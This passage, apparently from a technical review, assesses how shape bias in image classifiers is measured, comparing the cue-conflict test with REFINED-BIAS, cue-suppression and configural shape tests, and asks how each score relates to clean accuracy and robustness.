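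The same pattern would appear if the training itself raised both shape bias and robustness. Strong wave patterns carry most of an object's overall structure, and weak ones carry much of its fine surface detail. A network that spends its early training without the weak patterns has to learn from the strong ones, which should raise its shape bias. It should also become less sensitive to noise, because noise hides weak patterns first. Blur and reduced colour also give the network direct practice with damaged images. Blur training helped mainly against blur and JPEG compression, with little effect on noise or weather. This looks more like familiarity with a kind of damage than a general benefit of shape. The standard and diet networks both received ordinary augmentation, including some blur, but only the diet networks spent whole stretches of training on heavily degraded images.

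Lu and colleagues ran a control that could help separate these explanations. They trained a network on the same degradations in random order instead of from worst to best, and its shape bias ended up markedly lower. Comparing the two networks' robustness would show whether the extra shape bias from the worst-to-best order brings any benefit, but in the main article they compare only shape bias. The robustness tests there also consist of synthetic degradations and attacks, so they don't show whether the diet helps on sketches, renditions or newly collected photographs.

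## Whether the cue-conflict test measures reliance on shape

Random error in the cue-conflict score makes it rank networks partly by chance, so the correlation between shape bias and accuracy looks weaker than it is. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between networks. With a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.60 × √0.6 ≈ 0.46.

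Systematic error is more dangerous, because it can create a correlation or change its sign. For example, two hypothetical networks might both name the shape class on 20% of the conflict images, while one names the texture class on 60% of them and the other on 20%. Their shape biases would be 0.25 and 0.50, although they recognise shape equally often. If a training method damages texture recognition and also lowers accuracy in general, the networks it produces will have high shape bias and low accuracy, creating a negative correlation that has nothing to do with how well they use shape.

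### What the conflict images contain

Style transfer uses a neural network's internal features to separate an image's content from its style, but content and style in this sense may not match what people call shape and texture. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing models' accuracy on each class in the conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the conflict images seem to convey local contours better than overall outline. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information. This is unsurprising for manufactured objects, because their texture images show many small copies of the object.

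The two cues also aren't equally easy to see. In one image, elephant skin hides a keyboard's shape, and in another, clocks hide a bear's shape. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape class and the texture class of conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The human shape bias of 0.96 may therefore partly reflect textures that people couldn't identify.

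Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the icons people clicked on in the 2018 experiment were silhouettes, which may have made unsure observers more likely to choose shape. They also point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up local evidence from the whole image, so the texture class gets more evidence than the shape class.

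Several experiments show that the image background affects how often networks favor shape over texture. Tartaglini and colleagues gradually replaced the background with white. They showed each network three images and recorded whether it represented the first as more similar to the one with the same shape or the one with the same texture. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched images by shape in 2% of trials with the original background and in slightly more than half with a white one. Vision transformers, including CLIP, reached 70% to 80%. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rises linearly as the background texture fades back in. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that masking the background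 raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images did.

With masking, scores changed at very different rates across the networks Tartaglini and colleagues tested. Some of the variation in shape bias between models may therefore reflect how much a textured background influences their classifications. If masking raised every network's score by the same amount, the ranking and every rank correlation would stay the same.

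### The ratio and the list of answers

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often a model recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%.

Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets' internal values from 32 bits to 2 bits, which degrades the networks. Accuracy on clean images fell, yet the cue-conflict test showed a growing preference for shape. When they measured recognition of shape and texture separately, both had declined.

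Their other objection concerns the 16 permitted answers. If a network's first choice among all 1,000 ImageNet classes is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". With all 1,000 classes allowed, the first choice of ImageNet-trained CNNs was the shape class for 4% of the conflict images, the texture class for 21%, and some other class for about three quarters. Restricting the answers raised the shape and texture figures to 20% and 30%. However, these figures imply an average shape bias of 0.40, twice the average of the individual CNNs that Kim and colleagues list.

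This objection matters less for comparisons between models, because restricting the answers inflates recognition but leaves the order of the networks almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues publish the shape bias of 14 CNNs under both scoring rules, and the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.98.

### Scoring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict test called REFINED-BIAS, which shows a network one cue at a time. Ten of its 20 classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, honeycomb and cheetah. Each class has 300 source pictures, for a total of 6,000.

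Each shape image shows an object cut out of its background, with its interior blurred to weaken the texture and the remaining contours drawn in white on black. Each texture image consists of rearranged patches cropped from inside the object, away from its outline. People named the class correctly for 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images. CNNs, choosing among all 1,000 labels, were correct for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images.

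The score for each cue is the mean reciprocal rank. A network ranks all the classes for each image, and r is the position of the correct one:

cue sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + ... + 1/r_N) / N

If the correct class ranks first, second and tenth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts only first-place rankings. Kim and colleagues also calculate a new shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

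The table shows six of the 32 ResNet-50s in their study, which differ only in training. The clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network comes from Gavrikov and Keuper.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Newer recipe (A1) | 80.1 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
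| Newer recipe (V2) | 80.3 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 74.6 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive (MoCo v3) | 74.6 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial, perturbation size 8 | 54.5 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The network with by far the highest cue-conflict score is slightly worse at recognising contour drawings than the ordinary network. The A1 network is much better at it than the ordinary one, but its cue-conflict score is no higher, perhaps because it is also better at recognising texture. Networks like the highest-scoring one and networks like A1 are at opposite ends of the negative relation Gavrikov and Keuper found between shape bias and clean accuracy, so that relation doesn't show that the more accurate ResNet-50s are worse at using shape.

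Kim and colleagues validated the new test by predicting how five groups of training methods should affect shape preference and checking the scores against those predictions. They expected four groups to raise it and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. Scores on the new test matched all five predictions, while scores on the cue-conflict test matched only one, the increase from methods that distort texture. But the prediction about adversarial training is disputable, since earlier work had found that it makes CNNs more shape-biased. The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected increases was significant, and adversarial training had a significant effect.

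### The reversal of sign

Earlier studies disagreed about whether shape bias goes with higher or lower clean accuracy, and Kim and colleagues reproduced both results with the cue-conflict test. Networks that preferred texture had higher clean accuracy among the 32 ResNet-50s, but networks that preferred shape did among different architectures with the same training. With REFINED-BIAS, shape preference went with higher clean accuracy in both comparisons, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it contributes more to performance.

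The agreement is less secure than it looks, because the 12 adversarially trained networks strongly influence the first comparison. Their shape preferences under the new test are between 0.46 and 0.55, lower than those of most other networks, and the more strongly trained ones have low clean accuracy. Among the other 20 networks, the rank correlation between the new shape preference and clean accuracy, calculated from the published values, is about -0.3 and not significant. Adversarial training therefore helps produce the positive correlation under the new test, as it did the negative one under the old test.

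Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately gives a clearer result. Among the ResNet-50s, both sensitivities tend to rise with clean accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found the same in versions of CLIP and DINOv2. This pattern does not hold across architectures. For the 14 CNNs, the rank correlation with clean accuracy is 0.87 for shape sensitivity but -0.65 for texture sensitivity. Kim and colleagues link this trade-off to receptive field size, the area of the image that can influence one internal unit. CNNs with larger receptive fields were better at recognising shape but worse at recognising texture.

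All these results concern clean accuracy, since Kim and colleagues did not measure OOD accuracy. They therefore did not test whether shape sensitivity predicts robustness, whether it predicts it better than the cue-conflict score does, or whether any such relation remains after adjusting for clean accuracy.

A rough check is possible with eight ResNet-50s whose training matches that of networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's tables. One had ordinary training, two were trained partly on stylized images, and five had adversarial training. Shape sensitivity has a rank correlation of 0.90 with their accuracy on both ImageNet-C and sketches, while the cue-conflict score has a correlation of -0.93 with ImageNet-C accuracy. But shape sensitivity also has a correlation of 0.81 with clean accuracy, and the five adversarially trained networks come from a single series. The check shows mainly that the choice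 of score can change the correlation from positive to negative.

Even a thorough test would have a circularity problem, because white contours on a black background are unfamiliar images for a network trained on photographs. A network with high shape sensitivity has already coped with one distribution shift, so it would not be surprising if it also did well on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Removing one cue at a time

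Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lose when one cue is weakened or removed. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of the 16 classes and altered them in four ways. Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the contours of parts. A filter that smooths fine detail while sparing strong edges weakens texture, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

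| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet (an earlier CNN) | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
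| CLIP vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weaker but only 28% when the small squares were out of place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They also found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

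The result for the 6 × 6 grid is good evidence that a CNN doesn't classify by surface texture alone, because the shuffle leaves the texture inside each square unchanged. It is weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because the shuffle and the smoothing filter differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture information, while the shuffle left only about 18% of the shape information. A network could lose more accuracy under the shuffle just because the shuffle removes more information. The shuffle also adds artificial edges between squares, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

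The table also shows that cue-conflict and suppression tests can give opposite descriptions of the same model. CLIP models have a high cue-conflict shape bias, yet the one in the table loses less accuracy than any other network when shape is disrupted. CLIP probably recognises objects well from either shape or texture and favours shape when the two disagree, so its small loss of accuracy need not mean that it relies on shape less than the other networks do.

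Burgert and colleagues did not compare their measures with accuracy on the usual OOD test sets in their main article. But the measures themselves capture a form of robustness, and the networks most robust to one alteration tend to be robust to the others.

### Recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can't pass by ignoring texture. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which both pictures contain the same 16 square patches, arranged differently. For example, the patches form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network therefore can't identify both pictures from local detail alone.

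The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal classes. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score (1/9)², or about 1.2%. BagNets, which process only small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the edges where patches meet are not enough to identify the animals.

Scores varied widely across 86 models, even among models with similar clean accuracy. A supervised vision transformer with 76.4% clean accuracy scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a vision-language model of the same size with 75.0% clean accuracy, scored 77.8%. Stylized training, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer all raised the cue-conflict score substantially but had little or no effect on the configural score. These methods seem to make networks rely less on texture without teaching them how an object's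 parts fit together.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Doshi and colleagues tested a link to robustness. They correlated both scores with accuracy under five kinds of noise and with three other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with configural score | Correlation with cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object instead of the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
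| Reliance on phase, which carries the positions of edges | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Width of the frequency band used for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The configural score was the significantly better predictor every time. Its correlation with shape bias, as measured by the cue-conflict test, is 0.64. Applying the partial correlation formula to the published values gives a correlation of 0.69 between the configural score and noise robustness after controlling for shape bias, but only 0.23 between shape bias and noise robustness after controlling for the configural score. The configural score, which measures a more demanding kind of shape recognition, therefore seems to capture much of what shape bias predicts about noise robustness.

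However, Doshi and colleagues did not adjust for clean accuracy, and their collection ranges from BagNets to networks trained on billions of images. The top-scoring models, such as SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2, were trained on very large datasets, which could explain both their scores and their robustness. The pictures also imitate paintings, so they resemble renditions, which appear in web training data but are mostly absent from ImageNet. The comparison tests OOD robustness only with synthetic noise, not with sketches, renditions or newly collected photographs.

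Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, reached a similar result with ordinary photographs. They made a shape version of each image by smoothing colour within contours, and a texture version by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the image. They tested 43 classifiers on both. Each classifier's relative preference for shape, calculated from the results, correlated strongly with its cue-conflict score, which suggests that the older test captures a real difference between models.

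A combined score, which divides a model's average accuracy on the shape and texture versions of images by its accuracy on the originals, predicted robustness to corruption better than the cue-conflict score did. For example, the large ConvNeXt has a lower cue-conflict shape bias than RegNetY, another CNN (0.35 versus 0.46), but a slightly higher combined score (0.91 versus 0.90), and it kept more of its accuracy on distorted images (0.78 versus 0.71). Being able to use either cue seems to matter more than favouring one of them. But the combined score already measures how well a model keeps its accuracy on two kinds of altered image, so some correlation with robustness to other alterations is expected.

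### The case for the original test

Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict test to measure a network's relative preference for shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. A ratio is a reasonable measure of that preference, and the objection that it hides absolute ability applies to using it for other purposes. They used style transfer because silhouettes and edge drawings, though purer tests of shape, were too unfamiliar to CNNs to produce clear results. REFINED-BIAS reduces this problem by using easily recognised classes, but CNNs still recognise fewer than half of its shape images.

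Kayyam (2026) defends both the original finding and the method in *CNNs Don't See Shape*. Kayyam trained small networks on simple pictures in which every square had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either cue was enough to learn the task. The texture covered only the object, so the background can't explain the results. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the CNN's answers followed the texture. The CNN was also more accurate on texture alone than on shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed. This shows that a CNN can prefer texture when both cues are equally informative. But the pictures were only 28 × 28 pixels, and the cues in real photographs are more complex and less perfectly matched to the class.

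The defence succeeds in showing that standard ImageNet CNNs tend to follow texture on images like these, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the score predicts robustness. Most OOD images weaken or remove a cue rather than setting the shape of one class against the texture of another, so a network must recognise the object from whatever remains. The separate sensitivities measure that ability more directly.

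The ratio does have one advantage for this purpose, because it leaves out how many images a network recognises, whereas the configural score, the combined score of Heinert and colleagues and shape sensitivity all measure accuracy on altered pictures. A fair comparison would test how well each score predicts accuracy on newly collected photographs with intact texture, such as those in ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, as well as on sketches and corrupted images, and would adjust every score for clean accuracy.
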